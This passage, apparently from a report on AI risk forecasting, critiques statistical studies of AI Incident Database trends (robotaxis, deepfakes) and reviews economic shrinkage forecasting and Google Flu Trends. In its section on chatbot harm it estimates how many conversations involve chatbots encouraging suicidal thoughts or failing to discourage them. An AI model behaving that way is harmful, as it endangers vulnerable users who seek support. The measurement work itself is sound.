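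Nowcasting assumes that every incident has a date, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes some that do not. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped the state wrongly accuse families of fraud, and it is unclear when the faulty part came into use or when the harm ended. Some reports of car accidents also lump several crashes together without enough detail to separate them.

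The next step is to divide the count by exposure. In a regression, this means adding the logarithm of exposure to the equation for the logarithm of the expected count. Doubling the exposure then doubles the expected count, and the remaining terms describe the rate per mile or per user.

The adjustment for media attention adds another variable, the Google Trends index of how often people search for a term. For deepfakes, months with searches one standard deviation higher had 88% more incidents, though this estimate is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121). The adjustment can remove part of a real rise in incidents, because a wave of fraud also makes people search more. Abraham and colleagues did not make this adjustment for cars because they considered the bursts of coverage after fatal crashes to be short.

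The last step is to look for regimes, which are periods when incidents follow a consistent pattern. A hidden Markov model assumes that the world is in one of a few unobserved states each month, such as "calm" or "crisis". Each state has its own typical number of incidents and fixed probabilities of continuing or changing to another state the next month. Software finds the typical numbers and probabilities that best fit the series, then calculates how likely each state was in each month.

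Suppose calm months average 0.5 incidents and crisis months average 3, with Poisson noise. A calm month is followed by another calm month 95% of the time, and a crisis month by another crisis month 80% of the time. If last month was certainly calm, the chance that this month is a crisis is 5% before any incidents are counted. Two incidents this month raise that chance to only 13%, but if three more follow next month, the chance that next month is a crisis is 76%.

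Changepoint detection instead cuts the series into stretches with different averages. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which finds the cuts that minimise

sum of squared distances from each stretch's average + ρ × number of cuts

The penalty ρ keeps the algorithm from cutting everywhere. For the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 4, 3, 4, 3 and a penalty of 3, the total is 20 with no cut and 2 + 3 = 5 with one cut in the middle. Further cuts could remove at most 2 from the total, and each would add 3. With a penalty above 18, the algorithm would make no cuts, so the number of regimes depends on ρ as well as on the data.

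### The AIID against California's record

The AIID has 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of the 128 months, 57% have none, and no month has more than four. The hidden Markov model failed on such sparse data. Abraham and colleagues gave it six states to match their six phases and assumed that counts within a state follow a bell curve. With only five distinct values, the bell curves shrink toward spikes on single numbers, and an analyst can learn nothing about regimes from them. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest a Poisson version for future work.

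The phase labels come from simpler rules, based on how many standard deviations a month's count lies from the average and whether counts have risen over three months. These rules are also fragile, because the results depend on the exact boundary between "mitigated" and "unmitigated". A month with one incident scores about 0.44. If the boundary is below that score, 30% of months are endemic and unmitigated, compared with 10% if it is above. The paper gives the boundary as 0.3, which implies 30%, but reports 10%.

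Abraham and colleagues then ran the same analysis on both records from January 2019 onward. The correlation between monthly AIID incidents and monthly collisions was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Comparing collisions with AIID incidents two months later raised the correlation to 0.199, the strongest of the 13 time shifts they tried, but it was still not significant.

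The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck. If one record put half of all months in a phase and the other put a tenth there, they would agree on that phase in 5% of months by chance. Adding up such products for all the phases gives 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

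A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from months in which the AIID has nothing. It had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had collisions in all of them, so those months could never match. Even if all the others had matched, kappa would have reached only about 0.40 at the same level of chance agreement. (The figure of 85 months is itself doubtful, because the stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, has 74.)

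PELT found three changepoints in the AIID series and five in California's. Two of them coincide, in February 2021 and November 2024, but this is weak evidence that the series agree. All the changepoints fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, probably because common software for PELT checks only every fifth month by default. That leaves 14 possible dates. If three changepoints and five changepoints were placed on these dates at random, the two sets would share at least two dates about 27% of the time.

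The two records cover different events, so comparing them is not a clean test of news reporting. California's record includes minor collisions in one state. The AIID's 75 incidents come from several places and include a failure of the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance. Even a complete news record of such events would not track California's collisions month by month.

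Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AIID, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise is not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the AIID would have had no sign that a large fleet had stopped operating.

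### What the mileage adds

California's mileage data cover 48 months, from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, with a *p*-value of 0.274. If the true rate were constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The fall adds up to 1.1 incidents per million miles over four years, which would be important if it were real, but we can't establish that from these data.

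Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, drives the incident counts. But the raw counts were flat over those four years, so there was no rise to explain. The rate also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone, so expansion by companies elsewhere would raise the calculated rate even if no car became more dangerous.

US regulators require crash reports for automated vehicles nationwide, and Mengesha and colleagues count 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone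 would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, which is still below the 2024 rate.

### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects with a star. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. This index measures interest in free software, so it misses commercial services, and one star may correspond to a thousand fakes or none.

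Their regression predicts the number of incidents in month *t*:

log(expected incidents) = α + β₁*t* + β₂*t*² + β₃ × searches + log(star index)

The "excess risk" is the logarithm of the ratio of recorded to expected incidents. The change-point algorithm PELT divided this signal into three periods. On a standardised scale, it averaged −0.05 until June 2020, then −0.83 until February 2022, and +0.43 for the 43 months from March 2022. Raw counts did not surge until 2023, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the adjusted signal showed the change about a year earlier.

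However, the equation already includes a curve over time, so the signal shows only whether incidents ran above or below that curve. A break could mean that risk jumped, or that the curve had the wrong shape. The +0.43 is also an average over the whole period. When Abraham and colleagues grouped months individually by level and trend, 13 of the 43 fell into low-risk groups. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they date the surge set off by Roop to 2023.

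They tested the result by changing their settings. PELT found five stretches for penalties from 1.0 to 2.5, three for penalties from 3.0 to 7.5, and two for penalties of 8 or more. Half-lives of 6 and 12 months for the stars put the main break in February 2022. The rerun with the original 24 months and penalty put it in September 2021 and found four stretches, so it did not reproduce the main result. All four settings for the assumed noise in the counts gave a break. The setting they chose fits the counts worse than a lower one, but the lower one left too little variation for PELT to work with.

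The threshold between "dormant" and "endemic" could also lie anywhere from −0.05 to +0.43 without changing the classification. Those two numbers are the averages of the first and last stretches, so any threshold between them must separate the two.

All of these checks reuse the same incidents. If contributors to the AIID began looking harder for deepfakes in 2022, every version of the analysis would tend to find a break around then. Changing the settings can show that a result does not depend on any one of them, but only an outside record can show that the database follows real events. In Abraham and colleagues' own car data, the AIID's pattern of crisis and recovery held at every setting they tried, but its phases matched California's hardly more often than by chance.

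The label for the final stretch, February to September 2025, is less stable than the break. That stretch had the highest rate of any, at 13.2 incidents a month. Abraham and colleagues report one set of rules with three phases and another with six, and they divide the data into either three or five stretches. The label depends on which combination the analyst picks.

| Label for February–September 2025 | Three-phase rules | Six-phase rules |
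|---|---|---|
| Three stretches | Endemic and unmitigated | Endemic and mitigated |
| Five stretches | Dormant | Rare and mitigated |

The "dormant" label comes from applying the paper's stated rule, while the other three labels are the paper's own. In the five-stretch version, the signal for these months is back to +0.05 because the star index grew about as fast as incidents did. The paper prefers "unmitigated" because no outside measure has been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. Yet it also credits TikTok's August 2020 policy change with a large and significant reduction, based on a comparison of the three months before the change with the three months after. The same method shows a jump of almost equal size after Facebook launched a deepfake detection contest, so short-term swings could plausibly explain both results.

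Knowing the phase is little help in predicting future incidents. Three standard models fitted to the deepfake counts predict an average of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month over the next year. Their 95% intervals are 0 to 6, 5 to 12 and 12 to 21, so no outcome falls inside all three. Abraham and colleagues offer the mean of the three forecasts, 9.3 a month, as a planning figure and recommend preparing for several scenarios. They report no backtest that would help a planner choose among the models.

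### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics applied to the AIID alone can't determine a phase, and that experts should determine it with the statistics as one input. To demonstrate, they read the car reports themselves. They excluded Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and the few incidents outside California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in total mileage matter most. They identified three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that revealed a second large fleet, and the October 2023 incident that took Cruise off the road.

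Reading the articles has an advantage over counting them. Someone who reads about Cruise's suspension knows that its mileage is about to fall sharply, while in a monthly count the same articles are only one more incident. Abraham and colleagues go further in a conference abstract, claiming that expert reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss.

The evidence for that claim is thin, because the experts already knew the industry's history and presented their reading after analysing the California record used to check it. Waymo's incident falls before the shared period, so it can't be checked against the collisions. The California changepoints nearest to the two Cruise events are December 2021 and August 2023, which precede them by six and two months respectively. Even if both count as matches, the experts found only two of California's five changepoints. PELT also found two using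 the AIID, though not the same two. Abraham and colleagues also concede that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in how dangerous each car is.

A fair test would give several experts the AIID reports and ask them to write down dates and phases before anyone opened the official record. Comparing their answers with each other and with PELT's would show whether experts agree and whether expertise helps. The test is worth the effort because the press can present AIID's interpretations as research findings. In early 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a "study".

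### Trends, and when to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the public-health paper, propose a more cautious alternative. It begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Their main example asks how many conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

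The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range. Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where even experts can't agree or the range is too wide. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result, which depends only on directions of change:

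| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The AIID gives only a minimum number of harmful chatbot conversations, which is two for 2024 and, because of composite reports, between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two of these reports, OpenAI's statement about its users and a survey of chatbot characters that promote self-harm. The rule for such searches is to abstain if either year has fewer than three full matches. Because 2024 has only two, the AIID alone doesn't support a trend.

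Mengesha and colleagues therefore built tier 2 estimates. They estimated that US chatbots had about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots, which gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

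Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.7/3). To allow for error, the method treats each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulates many combinations. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of these simulations and rises in about 14%. The method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" according to how often the directions conflict, which gives a final result of 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The composite reports hardly affect this result, because even 110,025 is far below 4 million.

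The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesirable responses. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both and mostly cancel out when one is divided by the other. The whole decline in harm per conversation comes from one company's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, applied to every other chatbot. If rival chatbots did not improve, the true decline was smaller. "Mitigating" is also too reassuring a word, given an estimated 1.6 million additional harmful conversations.

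The two approaches differ most clearly on deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US residents lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. The AIID's matching entries imply between 13 and 1,101 victims in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. Investment fraud complaints to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but few of these complaints mention AI, and an older survey suggests that under 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or consumer organisation. Scammers do not report their attempts, so exposure is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they judged the evidence too weak and left the question unclassified.

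## Economic forecasts from hundreds of series

Economists had too many indicators and too little history long before AI safety forecasters did. Statistical agencies publish hundreds of series on prices, jobs, orders and interest rates, but someone forecasting inflation may have only a few decades of quarterly figures to estimate how much weight each series should get. The usual methods are principal component regression, ridge regression and the lasso. All three start from the same linear model, and economists have compared their forecasts for more than twenty years.

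### One model, different weights

Let *y* be the outcome, such as next year's inflation, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₖ be indicators on a common scale, each with an average of zero. The model is

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ + noise

Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared misses. Ridge and lasso add a charge for large weights. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, write both as one problem, which is to minimise

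sum of squared misses + λ × sum over all weights of [(1 − α)|β| + αβ²]

With α = 1 this is ridge regression, and with α = 0 it is the lasso. Values in between give a mixture called the elastic net. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example with A at 2, B at 1 and a count of 10, many pairs of weights fit exactly. The pair 5 and 0 has the smallest sum of absolute values, so a lasso with a very light penalty gives those weights. The pair 4 and 2 has the smallest sum of squares (20, against 25 for 5 and 0), so ridge gives those instead. If A rises to 3, the lasso predicts 15 and ridge predicts 14, a difference that comes entirely from the penalty.

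The lasso sets weights to exactly zero because its penalty per unit of weight stays the same as the weight shrinks. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty by 0.1λ under the lasso but only 0.01λ under ridge. When the indicators are uncorrelated and each indicator's squared values add up to 1, ridge divides every ordinary least-squares weight by 1 + λ, while the lasso moves each one toward zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 2, least-squares weights of 5, 1.5 and −0.5 become 1.67, 0.5 and −0.17 under ridge, and 4, 0.5 and 0 under the lasso.

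Principal component regression first combines the indicators into new variables called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most among those whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component is the one that varies most among such sums uncorrelated with the earlier components. The forecaster then regresses the outcome on the first few components and drops the rest. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.82 over 22 quarters, and the squared values of each add up to 22. The first component is their sum divided by √2, and its squared values add up to 22 × 1.82, or about 40. The second is their difference divided by √2, and its squared values add up to 22 × 0.18, or about 4.

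That total, *d*, is the component's squared singular value in the language of matrix algebra. It also determines what ridge does. Because components are uncorrelated, the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each one. For a component with values *c*, ridge picks the weight θ that minimises Σ(*y* − θ*c*)² + λθ². Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = Σ*cy*/(*d* + λ) = ordinary weight × *d*/(*d* + λ)

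since the ordinary weight is Σ*cy*/*d*. Ridge therefore shrinks every component a little or a lot, where principal component regression keeps it or drops it. The table uses a penalty of 4 and assumes that the forecaster keeps one component.

| *d* | Variance of the ordinary weight | Share kept by ridge | Share kept by principal component regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.025σ² | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.50 | 0 |
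| 0.4 | 2.5σ² | 0.09 | 0 |

The ordinary weight on the last component is a hundred times as variable as the weight on the first, so both methods discard most or all of it. They do badly if the outcome depends on that component. The shares that ridge keeps add up to 1.5, and statisticians call this sum the effective number of weights. However many indicators there are, the sum can't exceed the number of observations, because at most that many components have a *d* above zero.

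### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, because there is little theory to guide the choice. They divide the record into, for example, ten blocks, fit the model on nine with a given λ, and measure the error on the tenth. They repeat this until each block has been the test block, do the same for other values of λ, and keep the value with the smallest total error.

Standard software assigns observations to blocks at random. In a monthly series, February may then be in the test block while January and March are in the training data, which is a form of leakage. Pesaran and Smith use ten blocks that keep the observations in time order. They also find the best λ for each block and average the ten values, because one turbulent period could otherwise dominate the choice of λ.

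A short record makes this choice unreliable. Shi and Wang (2025), in *L2-Relaxation for Economic Prediction*, simulated 100 indicators driven by four common factors, which let them compare the best possible penalty with the one an analyst would pick from the data. Their method, L2-relaxation, is related to ridge and chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares for which no indicator's covariance with the misses exceeds a set tolerance. The errors below are average squared errors, excluding the noise that no method can predict. Strong factors substantially affect all 100 indicators, and weak factors only four.

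| Method | Strong factors, 50 observations, best setting | Strong factors, 50 observations, setting from data | Strong factors, 200 observations, setting from data | Weak factors, 50 observations, setting from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.037 | 0.767 |
| L2-relaxation | 0.120 | 0.222 | 0.059 | 0.674 |
| Ridge | 0.144 | 0.230 | 0.067 | 0.691 |
| Lasso | 0.207 | 0.322 | 0.103 | 0.808 |

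With 50 observations and strong factors, having to choose the penalty from the data raises the error of the penalised methods by 55% to 85%. Principal component regression avoids this increase because it needs only the number of factors, which is easy to find with a standard formula when the factors are strong.

With weak factors, using any indicators barely improves the forecast. Given how Shi and Wang generated the data, always predicting the outcome's true average would give an error of about 0.65 on this scale. None of the four methods does better than that with 50 observations, although a real forecaster would have to estimate the average.

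### Factor forecasts and why ridge resembles them

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, James Stock and Mark Watson (2002) condensed 215 monthly US series into a few components and used them to forecast eight variables, including industrial production and consumer prices, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They simulated what a forecaster would have predicted from 1970 to 1998, re-estimating the model as new data came in. The component forecasts were more accurate than forecasts from each variable's own past, from models with only a few variables, and from leading indicators. The improvements were larger for output and employment than for inflation.

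Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin (2008) tested two shrinkage methods, ridge and the lasso, as alternatives to principal components in *Forecasting Using a Large Number of Predictors*. They used 131 monthly US series to forecast industrial production and consumer prices a year ahead. The methods' forecasts were highly correlated and about equally accurate over a wide range of penalties.

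The formula *d*/(*d* + λ) explains why ridge and principal component regression agree. Economic series rise and fall together over the business cycle, so a few components have a very large *d* and the rest have a small one. Ridge keeps nearly all of the large components and little of the others, which is almost what principal component regression does. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin also worked out conditions under which the ridge forecast approaches the best possible one as the numbers of series and observations grow. The lasso is similarly accurate because, when series move together, a few of them can stand in for the whole group.

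The lasso's list of selected indicators is hard to interpret when two series are nearly identical. A small change in the data can make the lasso replace one with the other, while the forecast barely changes. An analyst who read the list as a set of causes would change their explanation every few months.

### Do a few indicators matter, or many?

A sparse model assumes that a few indicators matter and gives the others weights of zero, while a dense model assumes that many matter a little. The choice affects data collection as well as accuracy, because a regulator who believes in a sparse model would monitor five indicators closely and stop collecting the other fifty.

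The best argument for dense models applies when an outcome depends on something nobody can observe directly, such as overall demand in the economy. Suppose each indicator equals this hidden factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. One indicator alone leaves half of the factor's variance unexplained. With 100 indicators, the best forecast gives each a weight of 1/101 and leaves about 1% unexplained, because the noise averages out. Using only five would leave about 17%. Shi and Wang show that hidden factors produce non-zero weights on nearly all indicators except in special cases.

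Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2021) tested the assumption that only a few predictors matter in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*. Their model estimates both the share of predictors that matter and how strongly to shrink the weights of those that do, so its results can be sparse or dense depending on the data. They applied it to six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. Only one clearly supported a small set of predictors. In the others, the probability was spread over many models, often with many predictors. The "illusion" arises because a lasso with a substantial penalty selects only a few predictors even when many matter.

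However, this result depends partly on what the model assumes about the sizes of the weights. Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes (2020) changed those assumptions in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* and found that the apparent degree of sparsity changed too. The data in these applications may be too weak to determine how sparse the weights are.

The case for sparse models is strongest when an outcome has a few specific causes that don't move with the other indicators. If one of 20 uncorrelated indicators drives the outcome and all 20 vary equally, every component has the same *d*. Ridge then shrinks the useful weight by the same proportion as the 19 useless ones, and principal components give no reason to keep the useful indicator. A lasso can keep it and remove most of the rest. A short list is also easier to explain. Bianchi and McAlinn (2018), in *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions*,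 point out that an investor may have little use for a hidden factor that she can't identify as a source of risk.

Shi and Wang predicted China's annual producer-price inflation from that of 64 other countries, using 90 months for training and 25 for testing. L2-relaxation had the smallest typical error, at 0.79 percentage points, followed by ridge at 0.92, the lasso at 1.36, principal components at 1.50 and ordinary regression at 1.77. L2-relaxation was also the most accurate for prices in the building-materials industry, but there the lasso had a smaller error than ridge (1.79 versus 2.02). Both tests predicted one month's figure from other countries' figures for the same month, which is easier than forecasting the future.

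### Fifty-two candidates for UK inflation

Pesaran and Smith forecast UK inflation in a period when most forecasters failed. They began with 26 variables, such as wages, money growth, oil prices and US interest rates, and added the latest change in each, making 52 candidate predictors. For every quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023, they chose variables and fitted models using data from 1979 up to the date of the forecast. They forecast annual inflation one, two and four quarters ahead, with 13 forecasts for each horizon.

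They compared the lasso with a method that tests each candidate separately and keeps it only if its *t*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above 3.3 or below −3.3. The usual threshold is about 2. The stricter one would keep the chance of any candidate passing at about 5% if all 52 were independent noise. The tests also control for the principal components of the candidates, so a variable can't pass merely by following movements that the candidates share.

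The errors below are in percentage points. Each is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past UK inflation only | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
| Past UK and foreign inflation | 0.79 | 1.38 | 2.99 |
| Lasso on all 52 candidates | 0.97 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus lasso choices | 0.88 | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| UK inflation, plus variables that pass the tests | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
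| UK and foreign inflation, plus variables that pass the tests | 0.79 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| Bank of England | 1.33 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

The best forecasts one and two quarters ahead used only four predictors: the level of inflation and its latest change, in the UK and abroad. When the lasso could add other variables, the error two quarters ahead more than doubled. The lasso had also selected a measure of spare capacity just before output plunged in the pandemic, so it predicted a sharp fall in inflation in the third quarter of 2020 that didn't happen. An indicator that has been useful for forty years can still mislead when it moves far outside its past range.

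Selection clearly improved the forecasts only at four quarters ahead, where the separate tests reduced the error to 2.46. Pesaran and Smith trace this to a single very high forecast for the second quarter of 2022, made when 12 extra variables had passed the tests, so the ranking could be due to luck in one quarter. They did not test whether the differences were significant, because 13 errors are too few when errors in neighbouring quarters tend to be similar.

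The winning model draws on more series than its few variables suggest, because its foreign inflation figure is an average over other countries, weighted by their trade with the UK. The weights come from trade statistics instead of being fitted to UK inflation, so they combine many series into one without the variance that estimating weights would add. This only works if the forecaster has a good reason for the weights. The exercise can't settle whether sparse or dense models forecast better, since Pesaran and Smith did not forecast with ridge or with principal components alone.

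### Fitting factors and then selecting

Hybrid methods assume that the common movement matters and that a few indicators carry extra information. Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2021) propose one such method, FarmPredict, in *Bridging Factor and Sparse Models*. It first removes known patterns such as seasonal swings, then estimates the common factors by principal components. Next, it subtracts from each series the part the factors explain and uses a lasso to select among the remainders. The forecast combines the factors with the selected remainders.

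Subtracting the factors helps because correlations between indicators can lead the lasso to select the wrong ones. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators drive the outcome with weights of the same sign, and a third, irrelevant one has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The lasso can reliably leave out the third only if its two correlations add up to less than 1, but here they add up to 1.2. More data would not solve this. If the correlations came from a common factor, removing it would bring them close to zero, and the lasso could then separate the relevant indicators from the irrelevant one.

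Fan and colleagues tested FarmPredict on monthly growth in US industrial production, using 122 series from 1960 to 2019. Each forecast predicted the next month's growth from the previous 480 months of data. They report the average squared error divided by that of a model using only the past growth of production, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
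| Factors alone | 1.025 |
| Lasso on all series | 0.922 |
| Factors plus past growth | 0.922 |
| FarmPredict | 0.908 |

The FarmPredict paper describes its result as a strong improvement over traditional factor forecasts. FarmPredict does beat factors alone by 11%, but its advantage falls to 1.5% when the factor model also includes past growth, which is easy to add. The lasso matches that fuller factor model to three decimals, another case where sparse and dense forecasts are hard to tell apart. The paper also dates the first forecast to January 1990, but a 480-month window that starts in January 1960 runs to the end of 1999, so the test probably covers 20 years instead of 30.

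Bianchi and McAlinn instead sort 119 monthly US series into eight groups by subject, such as the labour market or prices, and make a separate forecast from each group. A second model then combines the forecasts, learning over time how biased each one is and how much it overlaps with the others. For US inflation from 1986 to 2015, this method beat the lasso, principal components and a simple average of the group forecasts. Policymakers can also see which subject is driving the forecast. Because the series are grouped by meaning, the choice of groups can't fit noise in the outcome.

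### Thousands of parameters and twelve months of data

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou predicted the next month's US stock market return from 15 standard variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates. They generated up to 12,000 new predictors by taking sines and cosines of random weighted sums of these variables. They then used ridge regression to fit a weight for each predictor from only 12 months of returns.

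They argue that nobody knows the true relation between the variables and returns, and that a large set of curves can approximate it better than a straight line can. The ridge penalty limits the variance. They proved that, under their assumptions and with enough shrinkage, investors who use larger models to decide how much to hold in stocks should earn more. In data going back to 1926, investment performance did improve as they added predictors well beyond the number of observations.

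In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Stefan Nagel (2025) disputes what the model learned. A ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the past outcomes in the training data, so the 12,000 weights reduce to 12, one for each month. With so many random curves, the weight on a past month depends on how similar its 15 variables were to today's. These variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast therefore becomes an average of the past year's returns with extra weight on recent months, which traders call a momentum strategy. The weights also shrink when the variables are volatile, so the strategy takes smaller positions at those times.

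Such a momentum strategy happened to make money in the historical data. Nagel also ran the method on artificial data in which high returns tend to precede low ones. If the model were learning from its training data, it would have reversed its bets, but it built the same momentum strategy and performed poorly.

This convincingly explains the result with 12-month windows without refuting the theory. Heavily penalised models can forecast well even with more parameters than observations, as the ridge forecasts of De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin show. But their accuracy then depends mostly on the penalty and the form of the predictors, and it may come from a rule that the analyst built in without noticing. Comparing the model with that rule would reveal this. For a series of AI incidents, the equivalent check is whether a large model beats a weighted average of the last few quarters.

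### What carries over to AI indicators

The algebra applies to any indicators, and so does the advice to start with the outcome's own past values. Forecasts from past inflation or past production growth were hard to improve on, even with 52 or 122 other series available. The case for dense methods also applies to AI indicators if a few hidden factors drive many of them. Researchers have examined that possibility most closely for benchmark scores.

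AI safety records are much shorter than these economic ones. Fan and colleagues had 719 months of data and Pesaran and Smith had about 160 quarters before their first forecast. The AIID yields four quarterly totals a year, and METR had measured 33 models by late 2025. In Shi and Wang's simulations, 50 observations were too few to choose a penalty well. A forecaster with 12 quarters of AI data would do better to fix the penalty in advance, or to average indicators within each subject with equal weights, than to rely on cross-validation.

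Economic definitions are also more stable. Fan and colleagues used only series with a complete record from 1960 to 2019, and 122 qualified. The same rule would exclude most AI evaluations, because models become too capable for them to measure, as has happened with METR's shorter tasks. Incident databases last longer, but what they count changes with their editors and with media interest.

Stable definitions don't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In February 2022 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 5.5% in early 2023, and it was 10.2%. Pesaran and Smith suggest using a long history to choose variables and possibly a shorter or more recent one to estimate their weights, because the relations between variables change. People forecasting AI safety indicators rarely have a long history, and the earliest data describe systems very different from current ones.

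Trends cause a further problem because two series that both rise over time are strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. The 98, 149 and 215 incidents recorded for 2022 to 2024 have a correlation of 0.997 with the calendar year, and would correlate just as well with any other series that grew in equal steps. Smeekes and Wijler (2019), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, warn that such false relations become more likely as the number of series grows, and that penalised regressions can't reliably separate them from real long-run links.

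The common remedy in economics is to work with changes or growth rates instead of levels. Smeekes and Wijler note that deciding which series need this is error-prone, because a test with a 5% error rate will misclassify about five of every 100 series that need it. The decision is usually easy for AI indicators, since most of them plainly trend upward, but the conversion loses one observation, which is a serious loss in a short series. The AIID's four quarterly totals of 101, 108, 109 and 148 become three growth rates of 7%, 1% and 36%, too few to estimate even one weight with any confidence.

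## Flu searches and civil wars: how validation fails

Forecasters usually guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they didn't use to fit it. This safeguard failed in two well-documented cases outside AI. Google's flu estimates did well on properly held-out data but later ran too high for two years. In civil war research, machine-learning models looked far more accurate than older ones because information about the outcomes had leaked into the predictors. Both fields had many candidate predictors and few independent events, as forecasters of AI indicators do.

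### Forty-five searches out of 50 million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report what share of doctor visits involve flu-like illness, but their figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google Flu Trends aimed to estimate the same share from Google searches within about a day. To build it, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues took the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2008 and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009).

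They tested each search separately in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. In each region they used cross-validation, fitting a model on 96 weeks at a time and testing it on the other 32. A search's score was roughly its average correlation with the official figures. They then combined the highest-scoring searches and found that the top 45 together gave the closest match. All 45 had some connection with flu. Of the next 55, 19 had none, including searches about high school basketball, which is popular during flu season. Accuracy dropped sharply after they added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

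The final model has a single weight, α:

log(*I*/(1 − *I*)) = α × log(*Q*/(1 − *Q*)) + noise

Here *I* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of all searches that are among the 45. The model fitted one weight to 1,152 observations, so nearly all the risk of overfitting came from the choice of searches.

Ginsberg and colleagues set aside the 42 most recent weeks of data, and the model's estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. During the 2007–08 season, they also sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model before the official figures came out.

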